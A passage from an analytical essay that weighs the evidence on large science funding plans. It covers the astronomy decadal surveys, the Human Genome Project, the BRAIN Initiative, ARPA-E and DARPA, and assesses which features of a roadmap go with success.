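This advice is sensible, but the review's general verdict that the survey process has "no major flaws" deserves less weight. NASA paid for the review, and the Academies were judging their own product. Of the committee's 14 members, two had chaired surveys under review and another worked for the Aerospace Corporation. The reviewers said nobody had complained to them of arbitrary results, but they had heard mostly from people who ran or used surveys.

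### The priorities of the 2020 survey

The latest astronomy survey, published in November 2021, reflects lessons from Webb. Its top space priority was a telescope to look for signs of life on Earth-like planets, now called the Habitable Worlds Observatory. The survey estimated the cost at $11 billion, put the launch no earlier than the 2040s, and recommended that NASA spend several years developing the technology before committing to a design.

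Their top priority on the ground was for the National Science Foundation (NSF) to help pay for two giant telescopes, the Giant Magellan Telescope in Chile and the Thirty Meter Telescope, planned for Hawaii. The 2001 survey had also ranked a telescope of this class as its top ground project, but 25 years later no American one is finished. Protests by Native Hawaiians have blocked construction of the Thirty Meter Telescope on Mauna Kea, its chosen site, since 2015. In September 2026 the project turned down a Spanish site and €1 billion in funding (Banks 2026, *Thirty Meter Telescope rejects La Palma as alternative host site*).

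NSF announced in December 2026 that the Thirty Meter Telescope would advance to final design, a stage the Giant Magellan Telescope had reached in 2025. EconoTimes' *NSF Advances Thirty-Meter Telescope Project to Final Design Phase* notes that reaching this stage does not guarantee construction. Another recommended project, a set of telescopes to study radiation left over from the Big Bang, lost the support of both NSF and the Department of Energy in May 2025.

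Congress has so far protected the surveys' programs from the deepest cuts. The White House asked to cut NASA's science budget by nearly half for 2026, and Congress refused. For 2027, the White House requested $3.9 billion, compared with about $7.3 billion the year before. A House committee approved $6 billion, and senators proposed $7.43 billion (Smith, 2026, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*). House members also backed a 20% cut to NSF, while senators wanted a small increase (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). The House and Senate had until December 11 to settle their differences.

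Planetary scientists have had less success with their top priority, bringing rock samples back from Mars. NASA's cost estimate for the mission reached $11 billion in 2024, and Congress withdrew support for the existing plan in early 2026. The senators' draft for 2027 would preserve the idea mainly as practice for sending people to Mars, so the mission may survive for a reason that has little to do with its scientific rank.

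It is too early to score the 2020 list. The National Academies' *Space Science Decadal Surveys* listed its midterm review as still in progress in September 2026. The 2010 list looks better now than it did in 2015, since Roman has launched and the list's top ground project, the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, has begun its survey of the southern sky.

### Planned telescopes and unplanned discoveries

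The plans look much worse when compared with what was discovered, which was the purpose of the spending, than with what agencies built. *Discovering the Unexpected in Astronomical Survey Data* (Norris, 2016) compared the goals in Hubble's funding proposal with a list of the telescope's ten greatest discoveries.

| How scientists came to the discovery | Hubble's "top ten" |
|---|---|
| It was a key goal in the funding proposal | A better measurement of how fast the universe is expanding |
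| Individual scientists planned it | Galaxies around quasars; masses of giant black holes; atmospheres of planets around other stars; gas shells around dying stars |
| Nobody planned it | Dark energy; a comet hitting Jupiter; the "deep field" images of distant galaxies; discs around young stars in Orion; the galaxies in which gamma-ray bursts occur |

Only one of the ten discoveries was a key goal. The unplanned ones include two of the three most cited and the only one to win a Nobel Prize. Norris concluded that a telescope's stated goals poorly predict what astronomers will discover with it.

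A second count covers 17 major astronomical discoveries over about 60 years. According to Norris, the radio astronomer Ron Ekers found in 2009 that seven came from planned tests or systematic studies and ten were unexpected. An earlier paper, *The SKA Mid-frequency All-sky Continuum Survey* (Norris, Basu and colleagues, 2014), gave Ekers's total as 18, also with seven planned. With either total, about 40% were planned.

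These counts are weaker evidence than they seem. The Hubble list came from *National Geographic* in 2005, and Norris himself calls it "admittedly subjective". Magazine editors like surprises. Suppose astronomers made 100 discoveries with a telescope, 80 of them planned. If the editors picked five of the 80 planned discoveries and five of the 20 surprises, half of their top ten would be unplanned, although only a fifth of all the discoveries were. The editors' preference is partly justified, because scientists do learn more from a result that nobody expected. But a list of famous discoveries still can't show how often plans succeed.

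The figure of one in ten is also the wrong measure, because it gives the share of discoveries that came from key goals rather than the share of key goals that led to discoveries. Norris's table includes only three key goals, so at most three of the ten discoveries could have come from them. One of the three goals did lead to one of the ten discoveries, which is a very good rate given that astronomers have used Hubble for thousands of other projects.

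Some of the labels are debatable too. Astronomers had over a year to prepare for the comet's collision with Jupiter, yet it counts as unplanned. The study of planets' atmospheres counts as planned, although nobody knew of a planet around another Sun-like star until five years after Hubble's launch. Two teams discovered dark energy, an unknown cause that makes the universe expand ever faster, while measuring the expansion, mostly with telescopes on the ground. They had planned the measurement, but the result astonished them. Norris also overstates his result when he writes that 90% of discoveries are unexpected, since somebody had planned half of those in his table.

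Norris had a reason to stress surprises, because he was arguing for software to find unexpected objects in large radio surveys. The 2014 paper used the same figures to argue for an all-sky survey with a new radio telescope. The data behind Ekers's count first appeared in a 2004 collection that made the scientific case for that telescope.

The record does support the narrower claim that astronomers have been better at choosing capable general instruments than at predicting what they would find with them. Every discovery on Hubble's list, including the unexpected ones, depended on a telescope that people had spent decades planning. When Bahcall's committee ranked SIRTF first in 1991, nobody had confirmed a planet outside the solar system. Astronomers later used SIRTF to make the first direct detections of light from such planets, and to help find seven Earth-sized ones around a single star.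 Webb's designers wanted to see the earliest galaxies. Astronomers using it did see them, and found far more bright ones than most theories had predicted.

Bahcall was a good judge of telescopes, but in 1990 he and two colleagues wrongly predicted that Hubble's longest exposures would not show many more galaxies than astronomers had already seen from the ground. Five years later Robert Williams, who directed the institute that operates Hubble, spent ten days of his reserved observing time on a nearly empty patch of sky. The image showed about 3,000 galaxies, most of them never seen before, and became one of the telescope's most cited results.

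A general-purpose telescope can still produce too little for its cost. SOFIA did, even though astronomers could use it for many kinds of infrared research. There may be other examples, since lists of great discoveries leave out telescopes that found nothing famous.

Norris still wants planners to set specific goals. A telescope that can meet difficult goals will probably be good at other things, and much of astronomy advances through the steady, predictable work that such goals describe. But he advises against building a telescope that can do only what its goals require. The Australian radio telescope he worked on was expected to produce about 70 petabytes of data a year, and its operators could afford to keep only the finished images, about 4 petabytes. The images are enough for the planned research, but anyone who later thinks of a new way to search the original data will find most of it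 gone.

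## Economic and publication studies, with and without comparison groups

The record of the decadal surveys can't show how much the committees' choices added, but economists have tried to estimate the added value of several other programs. Their methods range from adding up all the business in a field to comparing genes that differed only in when researchers could use them freely.

### A return of 141 to 1

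In his 2013 State of the Union address, President Obama said that every dollar invested in mapping the human genome had returned $140 to the economy. He announced the BRAIN Initiative seven weeks later. The $140 figure came from the nonprofit research company Battelle (2011), which estimated that the genome project and the research and business that followed it had generated $796 billion of US economic output by 2010. The project had cost the government $3.8 billion, or $5.6 billion in 2010 dollars, which gives a ratio of 141 to 1.

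Battelle used an input-output model, a table of what each industry buys from every other. The analysts first entered the "direct" activity: federal genomics research, an estimate of drug companies' genomics research, and the business of other genomics companies, estimated from how many people they employed. The model then added "indirect" activity, meaning what these organisations bought from suppliers, and "induced" activity, meaning what all the employees spent on food, rent and so on. Each of the three came to about $265 billion, so the total was about three times the direct activity.

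Federal genomics spending from 1988 to 2010 was $12.8 billion, less than 5% of the direct activity. Nearly all the rest was ordinary business by private companies, but the 141-to-1 ratio includes all of it as a return on the genome project. The ratio also leaves out the $7.2 billion the government spent on genomics after the project ended.

Battelle (2013) updated the total to $965 billion and gave a second ratio that included the later federal spending. It also reported value added, which is a company's sales minus what it buys from other companies. Value added counts a chemical sold to a testing laboratory once, whereas output counts it both in that sale and in the price of the test.

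| Calculation | Dollars per federal dollar |
|---|---|
| 2011: output, counting only the project's cost | 141 |
| 2013: output, counting only the project's cost | 178 |
| 2013: output, counting all federal genomics spending | 65 |
| 2013: value added, counting all federal genomics spending (worked out from Battelle's figures) | 32 |

Even 32 to 1 is not a return in the usual sense, because it ignores what would have happened without the project. If the same industry had grown up two years later without it, the country would have missed about $130 billion of output by 2012 at the latest yearly rate, or 13% of Battelle's total. Many of the industry's employees would also have had other jobs in the meantime, and the government could have spent the $3.8 billion on other research. The model can't subtract any of this, and its estimate of spending effects would be the same whether or not the sequencing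 produced new data.

The choice of what to count affects these ratios more than the quality of the research does. NHGRI noted that another study, released on the same day as Battelle's first report, credited the whole NIH budget of $31.2 billion for 2010 with $68 billion of economic activity, a ratio of about 2 to 1. Battelle's ratio of 141 to 1 is higher mostly because Battelle included two decades of private business, though the genome project may well have been a better investment than the average NIH grant.

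Battelle's sponsors also had an interest in a high figure. Life Technologies, which made sequencing machines, paid for the first report through its foundation. A coalition that lobbies for a larger NIH budget paid for the second, with extra money from Life Technologies.

Bob Cook-Deegan, who wrote a history of the genome project, thought Battelle's main message was probably right but called the ratio "absurdly high". In a comment on a summary of the report by Zuhn (2011), he pointed out that private companies had invested more in genomics than governments and nonprofits had, and that Battelle had counted much of this investment as a result of the project. Simon Tripp, who co-wrote the report, replied that the ratio was "prone to misinterpretation". He compared the federal money to "the tinder that lit the fire, not the only wood on the fire". People in industry had told Battelle that sequencing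 technology was not advancing before the project. That is some evidence that the project added value, but it comes from interviews, not from Battelle's model.

### BRAIN grants and ordinary grants

A study with a comparison group can at least show that a program did worse than the alternative. In *The NIH BRAIN Initiative's impacts in systems and computational neuroscience*, Bader, Bingham and colleagues, all NIH staff, examined about $1 billion in BRAIN grants awarded from 2014 to 2023 for research on brain circuits. They added a comparison group of 127 standard NIH grants in similar fields after the journal *eLife* called the evidence in their first version "incomplete".

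They counted papers and citations and used the relative citation ratio, which compares a paper's citations with those of papers on similar topics from the same year. A paper with the typical number of citations scores 1. The table gives medians for the standard grants and the two largest kinds of five-year BRAIN grant.

| Type of grant | Papers per grant | Citations per grant | Relative citation ratio | Papers per $1 million |
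|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRAIN, large teams | 25 | 669 | 2.6 | 2 |
| BRAIN, smaller projects | 4 | 48 | 1.7 | 2 |
| Standard NIH | 9 | 191 | 1.1 | 5 |

BRAIN papers drew more citations than other papers on their topics, but standard grants produced more than twice as many papers per dollar. The cost comparison is somewhat unfair to BRAIN because NIH often paid the first three years of a BRAIN grant at once, so some of the money in the table had not yet had time to produce papers.

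Bader and colleagues concluded that the program had been "fiscally efficient". That is hard to defend for the smaller projects, which received 14 citations per $1 million, compared with 117 for standard grants. The study reports 195 for the large teams, the highest of any type, but this doesn't fit its other results. Two papers per $1 million, at about 27 citations each, would give 54 citations. Medians don't have to multiply exactly, but the difference is large.

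The study also measured how often a smaller, shorter grant led to a bigger one. Of the 17 team projects that NIH funded in 2014 and 2015, 59% won a bigger BRAIN team grant, while only 13% of standard neuroscience grants won a renewal. However, the bigger grants grew out of the same program in 2017, and NIH awarded both, so the high rate may mean that the projects went well or that NIH was keen to continue the program.

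*eLife* now calls the paper a "convincing summary" of ten years of funding, which is fair, but the paper is much less convincing as an estimate of added value. The standard grants included research on diseases and on single cells, which has different publishing habits. A stronger study would compare winners of BRAIN grants with applicants who narrowly missed one, to allow for differences between the scientists.

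### Start-ups that ARPA-E funded or turned down

Researchers have tried something close to that with ARPA-E, the US energy agency founded in 2009 on DARPA's model. *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) followed 25 young companies that won awards in 2010 and compared them with companies drawn from a set of 1,287 US clean-technology companies founded between 2005 and 2010. One comparison group was applicants that ARPA-E had rejected but publicly encouraged, which suggests they came close to winning.

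Before the awards, 56% of the winners had raised venture capital, compared with 18% of the rejected applicants. The researchers therefore adjusted for each company's earlier funding, earlier patents, age and line of business. They also repeated the analysis on 238 companies matched on the same features.

From 2011 to 2014, the ARPA-E companies filed successful patent applications at about twice the rate of similar companies (95% interval 1.5 to 3.2 times). Rejected applicants patented no more than companies that had never applied, so the kind of company that applies to ARPA-E doesn't explain the difference.

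The business results depend on the choice of comparison group. Companies funded by ARPA-E did much better than rejected applicants, which raised only about a tenth as much venture capital as similar companies that had not applied. But the funded companies had no clear advantage over the similar non-applicants in venture capital, survival, or the chance of being acquired or going public. With only 25 funded companies, the study could have missed a large effect. Its 95% interval for venture capital runs from 0.7 to 5.1 times the amount that the similar non-applicants raised.

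Goldstein and colleagues could not tell whether ARPA-E made its companies more inventive or was good at finding inventive ones. ARPA-E's program directors choose projects largely on their own judgement, and they may notice promise that doesn't show up in a company's earlier patents or funding. They may also encourage companies to patent, so part of the increase in patents could come from companies filing more patents on the same inventions. Picking well would be valuable too, but a funder adds little by picking companies that would have succeeded anyway.

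One comparison in the study bears directly on roadmaps. The Energy Department's older office for renewable energy and efficiency planned its spending by mapping how existing technologies were likely to develop, while ARPA-E looked for areas other funders had overlooked. The start-ups the older office funded in 2010 patented no more than similar companies. In the matched sample, they raised more venture capital than companies with neither kind of award, though their result could not be distinguished from that of ARPA-E's companies. The two offices also differed in how closely they managed projects, so the comparison is only weak evidence about the value of planning from a roadmap.

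Goldstein and Kearney studied how ARPA-E selects projects and found that its program directors' choices let it fund more uncertain ideas, with no significant loss in short-term performance. That is reassuring for people who worry that giving directors so much freedom wastes money, but short-term performance doesn't test the main argument for uncertain ideas, which is that a few of them prove valuable much later.

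### Genes that were free to use and genes that were not

The best evidence on added value in any of the five cases comes from the rivalry between the public genome project and the company Celera. The public project posted new sequence online within 24 hours, for anyone to use. Celera started sequencing in 1999 and stopped in 2001, when it had 1,682 genes that the public project had not yet reached, about 6% of the total. Academic scientists could use Celera's data for non-commercial research. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data had to negotiate a licence. These restrictions ended for each gene when the public project sequenced it again, in 2002 or 2003.

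In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, Williams (2013) used this to ask whether the restrictions held back later research. She counted the papers that linked each gene to a disease or other trait and checked whether any laboratory offered a diagnostic test based on it. She then made three comparisons, with the second and third each addressing a weakness in the one before.

Williams began by comparing Celera's genes with the other genes sequenced in 2001. By 2009 Celera's genes had an average of 1.2 papers each, and the others had 2.1. Laboratories used 3% of Celera's genes in a test, compared with 5.4% of the others. But the public project had targeted some medically important genes early, so the genes left to Celera may have been less interesting. Papers from before 2001 suggest they were. When she adjusted for those papers, the gap shrank to between 20% and 30%.

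Next she followed the same genes over time. A gene's biology stays the same when its legal status changes, so this removes the effect of any fixed difference between Celera's genes and the rest. Research on a gene rose in the first year after the gene became free and stayed higher. While Celera's restrictions lasted, a gene had about 0.11 fewer papers a year, a large difference given that the average gene had only about a quarter of a paper a year.

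The public project may still have freed the most promising genes first, so Williams looked only at Celera's genes and compared the 1,047 that became free in 2002 with the 635 that had to wait until 2003. Earlier papers did not predict which genes had to wait, so the delay was close to random. Scientists soon published at similar rates on both groups, but what they knew about the genes freed later stayed roughly a year behind, so the one-year restriction seems to have caused a lasting delay.

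This is strong evidence that open release was valuable, compared with Celera's terms, for genes that had already been sequenced. It doesn't show how much sooner the project produced the sequence, or whether $3.8 billion was a reasonable price. Williams says she did not judge whether Celera's entry was good overall. The public project sped up its plans after Celera appeared, and if competition led to the whole genome being sequenced sooner, that may have outweighed the harm to work on 6% of the genes.

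The effect may also be smaller for science as a whole than it was for Celera's genes. If scientists avoided restricted genes and studied free ones instead, the gap between the two groups of genes would overstate the research lost. The result also doesn't apply to every kind of ownership. Bhaven Sampat and Williams later studied patents on human genes and found that the patents had, on average, little or no effect on later research. Celera's terms, or the difficulty of negotiating with the company, may have discouraged research on its genes.

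This result is useful to funders because planners can copy the decision behind it. The genome project's leaders chose to release data within a day, which probably increased the benefit of every gene they sequenced, whether or not their medical predictions came true.

### The price of changing a scientist's topic

A roadmap changes the direction of research only if scientists follow it. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change direction, using NIH's requests for applications, which invite research on chosen topics and set aside money for the winners. He used software to compare the text of each request with a scientist's published papers. He then estimated how this similarity and the money on offer affected the chance that the scientist would apply, allowing for the number of likely competitors.

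The similarity of scientists' work to a request mattered far more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. NIH would have to offer about four times as much expected funding to offset a drop of one standard deviation in similarity. An earlier version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this at an extra $1 million a year.

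One standard deviation is a modest change of subject. Myers gives the example of scientists who have just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be a close next project, and a monkey vaccine against a relative of HIV would be one standard deviation further away. Persuading neuroscientists to take up a new kind of theory, or chemists to work on batteries, would presumably cost much more.

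The estimate may be too high for some purposes. NIH staff said they often use these requests to fill gaps where few scientists have applied for money, and scientists may have avoided those topics for good reasons. The estimate also describes people who have already published. A graduate student who hasn't yet chosen a speciality has less to give up, so a funder with ten years to work with might do better to train new people than to persuade established scientists to switch.

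Steering research may be worthwhile despite high switching costs. Myers found that scientists who pursued targeted grants were more productive, which may more than offset the extra expense. But the 2018 version of his paper described the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research as "quite similar", so the balance is probably close and sensitive to the method. His results also give funders a reason to be careful when they count grants on a new topic, because the scientists who are easiest to attract were already doing nearly the same work, and some might have done it without the program.

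Sabrina Howell and three colleagues came closer to testing prescribed topics directly by studying a US Air Force program that gives research awards to small companies. In some competitions, the Air Force asked for a specific technology, while in others it invited companies to propose anything it might find useful. Within each competition, they compared companies that scored just high enough to win with companies that just missed, which should be alike in most other ways. Winning an open competition made a company more likely to raise venture capital and to sell to the military later, while winning a competition for a specified technology had no clear effect on either.

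This is good evidence that the open awards added something, but weaker evidence that specifying the technology caused the difference, because the open competitions attracted younger companies with less experience of military contracts. Developing a product on a small award is also very different from sequencing a genome, which no company would have proposed to do on such a budget.

Funders can also change how scientists work without choosing their topics. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked a national sample of US academics how hypothetical grants of randomly chosen size and length would affect their research. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but not researchers without tenure. Both longer and larger grants made people less concerned with speed. Random assignment makes differences between the answers easy to interpret, though people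 may behave differently when the money is real. If the answers do match real behavior, a ten-year plan that pays for risky work through researchers on short contracts will get less risk-taking than its funders expect.

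## Which features of a roadmap went with success

A funder can check some features of a plan before its outcome is known, such as whether the goal is measurable and who will control the money. The table compares five plans on nine such features. DARPA and the decadal surveys have no single plan to score, so the table uses Strategic Computing for DARPA and the 1991 astronomy survey for the decadal surveys.

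| | Genome project | Human Brain Project | BRAIN Initiative | Strategic Computing | 1991 astronomy survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable endpoint | Yes | No | In part | Yes | Yes |
| Method already working at small scale | Yes | Unclear | In part | In part | Yes |
| Partial results useful on their own | Yes | In part | Yes | Yes | In part |
| Tools and data open to all | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
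| User waiting for the result | Yes | Unclear | Yes | In part | Yes |
| Competing teams or approaches | Yes | No | Yes | In part | In part |
| Independent cost estimate | In part | Unclear | No | Unclear | No |
| Broad agreement in the field | In part | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Control by one leader or small group | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **Delivery** | Yes | No | Mostly, so far | In part | Mostly |
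| **Benefit** | In part | Unclear | Unclear | In part | Yes |

In the delivery row, the Human Brain Project is graded on the aims that won it funding, which its leaders later changed. Its benefit is unclear because experts disagree about it. BRAIN's benefit is unclear because treatments take more than a decade to develop. Many other entries are also judgement calls, and anyone filling in such a table already knows how the programs ended.

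### How little five cases can prove

The last feature in the table is control by a small group. The two plans with this feature fell furthest short of what they promised. With only five cases, a pattern this neat often appears by chance, so it doesn't show that funders should avoid concentrated control.

Suppose a coin toss decided whether each of the five programs had each of the nine features in the table. The chance that exactly the successful programs would have a given feature is 1 in 2⁵, or 1 in 32, so the chance that at least one of the nine features would match the outcomes perfectly is 1 − (31/32)⁹, about 25%. A feature found in all the failed programs and none of the successful ones would look just as meaningful, and counting those too raises the chance to 1 − (15/16)⁹, about 44%.

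Debatable entries make this worse. If one entry for each of the ten features could be argued either way, somebody could find a perfect match or mismatch by chance about 74% of the time. Even with no debatable entries, a comparison would need nine programs to bring that chance below 5%.

The features also tend to occur together. BRAIN and the astronomy survey both began with a committee that consulted its field for a year or more, so both plans had broad agreement and shared control. Five cases can't show which of these mattered. The details of how a feature helped or failed to help, along with other kinds of evidence, give better reasons to think it matters.

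### Endpoints, methods and partial results

The genome project's numerical targets let its managers see by 1993 that they were ahead of schedule and could aim higher. Strategic Computing also had numerical targets for almost everything, but its engineers ended up tuning the land vehicle for demonstrations. Meeting a target may also have little to do with the eventual benefit, since only one of Hubble's ten most celebrated discoveries was a key goal of its funding proposal. A measurable endpoint is therefore a better sign that a project will deliver what it planned than that the results will be beneficial.

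A method that already works on a smaller problem seems more informative. In the early 1980s, biologists began to map the DNA of yeast and of a tiny worm by cutting it into pieces, copying the pieces and working out their order. Cook-Deegan (1991) reports in *The Human Genome Project* that both maps looked promising by 1986. The worm's genome is about as big as a small human chromosome, so mapping human DNA would mean extending the same method to a larger genome.

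The Human Brain Project also had a small-scale method, in a sense. Markram had been simulating a piece of rat cortex since 2005. The simulation ran, but critics said it did little to explain how the brain works, and Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* reports that by 2015 he had still not published a comprehensive peer-reviewed paper on it. The worm map was already doing on a small scale what the human map was supposed to do, whereas the rat simulation had not yet established the key claim, that simulating neurons leads to understanding the brain.

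Expert systems are a harder counterexample. They gave useful advice in several narrow fields before 1983, but DARPA still failed to turn them into general software. A small success may depend on something that doesn't scale, in this case engineers writing the rules by hand for each task.

Useful partial results limit the loss if a plan stops early. The geneticist Walter Bodmer made this argument for the genome project in 1986, saying that a quarter or a third of the sequence would already be valuable, whereas nobody gains from getting an astronaut a third of the way to Mars. Similarly, Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015) reports that mediators asked the project's directors to break the simulation into smaller parts.

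The Webb telescope is a counterexample, because it was useless until it was complete and has still been a great scientific success. But because a half-built telescope is worth so little, funders find it hard to stop paying when the price rises. Useful partial results probably don't make a project more likely to reach its full goal, but they reduce the loss if funders chose the wrong project.

### Open data, waiting users, rivals and costs

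The case for open data is the best supported, because researchers did more work on genes that were free to use than on those that Celera restricted. A funder could have seen part of the genome project's open-data policy in advance. Its planners wrote in 1988 that everyone should have free access to the data, but the rule about releasing sequences quickly came out of meetings in Bermuda that began in 1996. Openness makes good data more valuable, but it doesn't create demand. The Human Brain Project also offered open data and software, and hospitals made little use of its medical platform.

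Geneticists were certainly waiting for a map of human DNA. In 1983 researchers traced the gene for Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder, to the tip of chromosome 4. After seven years of intensive work, they still had not found the gene itself when Cook-Deegan wrote his history. With a stored, ordered set of DNA copies from that region, they could have started examining the right stretch immediately. GAO also ranked demand as one of the two most important of its four factors in DARPA's transitions.

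But a customer can be too eager. In the late 1990s DARPA and the US Army began the Future Combat System, which was meant to bring robots into ground combat. *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies* (Bonvillian, Van Atta and Windham, 2019) describes the program as overambitious and blames the Army for rushing to acquire it. The Secretary of Defense cancelled it after the government had spent about $20 billion.

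Competition helps most when nobody knows which approach is best. The genome project's planners expected rival groups to spur each other on and to show the funder which deserved more money. Once the methods had settled, there was more reason to concentrate the work. Genetic Literacy Project's *The Human Genome Project*, a reprint of an NHGRI fact sheet, explains that the project had to use a modest number of major centres to save money. Astronomers often gain by merging rival plans, as they did with ALMA.

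Independent cost estimates are useful in fewer cases. One would have helped the astronomers who ranked the Webb telescope using an estimate that was a tenth of its final cost, but the genome project stayed close to its $3 billion budget without one, partly by luck. The figure first came from Walter Gilbert, a Nobel laureate and supporter of the project, who in 1986 multiplied 3 billion bases by a dollar each. Two years later the planners reached the same total for a much broader project. The genome project could also adjust its work to the money available, which is much harder to do with a telescope.

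### The fight over the genome project

A funder who polled molecular biologists in the summer of 1986 would probably have rejected the genome project. The Department of Energy had proposed it. Bernard Davis, a Harvard microbiologist, later complained that the proposal came from an administrator who wanted to bring "big science" into biology rather than from geneticists with a pressing need.

According to Cook-Deegan, the argument reached its peak that June at a meeting at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Gilbert told an evening session that at the current rate of 2 million bases a year, sequencing the full human genome would take a thousand years. He suggested a dedicated effort of 30,000 person-years. When he wrote the cost on the board, the audience reacted strongly. The geneticist David Botstein said that if Lewis and Clark had mapped the American West a millimetre at a time,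 they would still be somewhere in North Dakota. He feared that researchers would become "indentured" to a mindless task, and the audience applauded. Many also expected the project to take money from their own research.

The published debate probably made opposition look weaker than it was. In *The Case Against Gene Sequencing*, the cancer biologist Robert Weinberg wrote that critics were quieter in public because many people thought it foolhardy to argue against a project that promised so much data.

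That autumn the National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academy of Sciences, set up a committee to decide whether the project made sense. Its chairman, Bruce Alberts, had published an editorial against large targeted projects in biology. The members included supporters such as Gilbert and James Watson, as well as two known sceptics, Botstein and Shirley Tilghman. Alberts and the study director, John Burris, devoted the early meetings to what the technology could do and left policy until later.

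Gilbert then resigned to start a company that would sequence the genome for profit. Cook-Deegan thinks this helped, because Gilbert had argued so forcefully that other members hardened their opposition to him. His replacement, Maynard Olson, who led one of the yeast-mapping groups, proposed that funded projects should promise to improve the scale, speed, cost or accuracy of the work by a factor of three to ten. By the end of the March 1987 meeting, the sceptics supported a redefined project.

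The National Research Council's *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (1988) turned most of the objections into changes to the plan.

| Concern | What the committee proposed |
|---|---|
| Sequencing is slow, expensive and dull, and most of the genome looks like "junk" | Make maps first, and put off large-scale sequencing until better technology exists |
| The project will take money from small laboratories | Use new money only, and award it by peer review |
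| Centralised "big science" will replace good ideas | Start with competing groups, and build no large sequencing centres yet |
| A human sequence will be hard to interpret alone | Study mice, flies, worms, yeast and bacteria as well |

In the meantime, laboratories would try to sequence stretches of about a million bases, five to ten times longer than anyone had managed. The committee hoped these pilots would reveal problems, such as repetitive DNA that makes the pieces hard to assemble, before they became expensive. It was right to worry about repetitive DNA, which was the main reason the 2003 sequence had gaps.

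Opinion took time to change. The Scientist's *NAS Report* notes that the Nobel laureate David Baltimore urged caution in a major speech the month the report came out. But Time's *The Gene Hunt* credits the report with shifting opinion in favor of the project, which Baltimore supported by then. Botstein, who had joined the project's advisory committee, still wanted to be able to "slap it down if it becomes a monster".

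Burris, Cook-Deegan and Alberts wrote in *The Human Genome Project after a decade* (1998) that the report was the basis for the first joint NIH-DOE plan. Two of the three were judging their own work, but the 1990 plan's emphasis on maps and cheaper technology supports their claim.

Even then, many biologists objected. *The Human Genome Project is simply a bad idea*, by Utz, describes a campaign in early 1990 in which 55 people from 33 institutions wrote to the head of NIH, all complaining about the cost. One of them, Janet Stavnezer, wrote that most of the genome was "junk as far as we can tell", but has since called the project "most important and wonderful". Utz wrote this history for NHGRI and quotes no other letter writer's later opinion, so it doesn't show how many changed their minds.

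The opponents of the genome project in 1986 were largely right about the version proposed at the time, and their objections improved the plan. Sequencing everything at Gilbert's price of a dollar a base would have cost more than ten times as much as at the price the laboratories reached in 2002. The opponents were wrong, though, if they thought a genome project could never be worthwhile.

The committee estimated that humans have about 100,000 kinds of protein, with roughly one gene for each, but the number of genes is closer to 20,000. The error did little harm because none of the committee's main advice depended on the number. Its weakest advice was that a single agency should lead the project. Most members favored this, but the committee had barely studied the question and had never met to discuss it. By 1988 NIH and DOE each had a genome program with a budget and supporters in Congress,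 and both agencies stayed in the project.

The Human Brain Project's critics got a similar hearing, but only after the project had been funded and had started work. Science|Business' *Scientists await details of reform of the controversial Human Brain Project* reports that after the change of leadership, Zachary Mainen, an organiser of the open letter, still couldn't tell what difference it would make. BRAIN's officials listened sooner. Scientific American reports that they put the program on hold while scientists redefined it in public workshops.

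Agreement can also be a misleading sign that a roadmap chose well. The National Academies call community-wide consensus "arguably the most important goal" of a decadal survey, but the 1991 committee's unanimous list included SOFIA.

The number of people who supported a plan at the start was a poor guide to how it turned out. Whether opponents could change the plan before the money was committed was a better guide.

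### Control by one leader

The European competition that chose the Human Brain Project also chose the Graphene Flagship, a program to find industrial uses for graphene, a very thin form of carbon. The two projects had the same funder, secret jury and promised budget. Scientific American reported in 2015 that the graphene project had avoided controversy and was attracting companies quickly. Its leaders ran it as a loose, open network, while the Human Brain Project in its early years was under concentrated control.

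This is a closer comparison than any in the table, but the projects differed in more than their leadership. The graphene team was developing a known material, which is much easier to plan than explaining the brain. Avoiding controversy for two years is also a low standard for success.

DARPA provides evidence on both sides. William Godel, its deputy director, ran a large program called Project AGILE to support US forces in Vietnam. According to Bonvillian and colleagues, DARPA's directors knew little about what he was doing, and much of the work was naive and badly managed. The program included early research on Agent Orange and other defoliants. Charles Herzfeld, one of those directors, later called AGILE "an abysmal failure, a glorious failure".

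But DARPA has always given individuals a lot of control, and some used it very well. In 1962 J. C. R. Licklider became the first head of its computing office. He had a strong personal vision of people working directly with computers, and the research he began led to the network that became the internet.

Licklider funded other people's research, whereas Markram had a say in funding his own projects and Godel escaped his own agency's supervision. These cases suggest that a funder should worry less about how much power a leader has than about whether the leader's own team gets the money and whether outsiders can check the work.

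### When the DARPA model suits a problem

*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2019) describes the DARPA model as a flexible organisation whose program directors have the authority to design programs, choose projects and manage them closely. Economists and policy researchers have asked when it makes sense to give one person so much freedom.

They argue that the model suits research that meets three conditions. First, the research should serve a practical mission, so that directors have a basis for choosing between projects. Second, the technology should be young, with a lot of room to improve. They place the model near the start of an S-curve, in which a technology's performance tends to rise slowly, then quickly, and then level off as it nears its limits. At that early stage, experts disagree about which approach will work, and a committee might reject all the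 unusual ones. Third, the existing system for developing ideas should be working badly, so that promising ideas go unfunded or never reach the people who could use them.

These conditions help explain why the genome project needed different management at different times. In 1988 sequencing was at an early stage of development, and it made sense to back many groups with different ideas. Ten years later the method was established, and the main task was to run it cheaply on a huge scale. A large telescope is in that position from the start of construction, because the builders need to agree on one design.

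Azoulay and colleagues argue mainly from the history and design of the agencies, so their conditions are a reasonable theory that still needs testing. Strategic Computing had a military mission and a young technology but still failed at its original purpose, which is a reason not to rely on the conditions too much.

### Which features have more than one kind of evidence

Open data has the strongest support, because Williams's comparison of genes doesn't depend on how anyone scores the five programs. But the evidence is about data from one field, so it is less informative about software or research that could be dangerous to publish.

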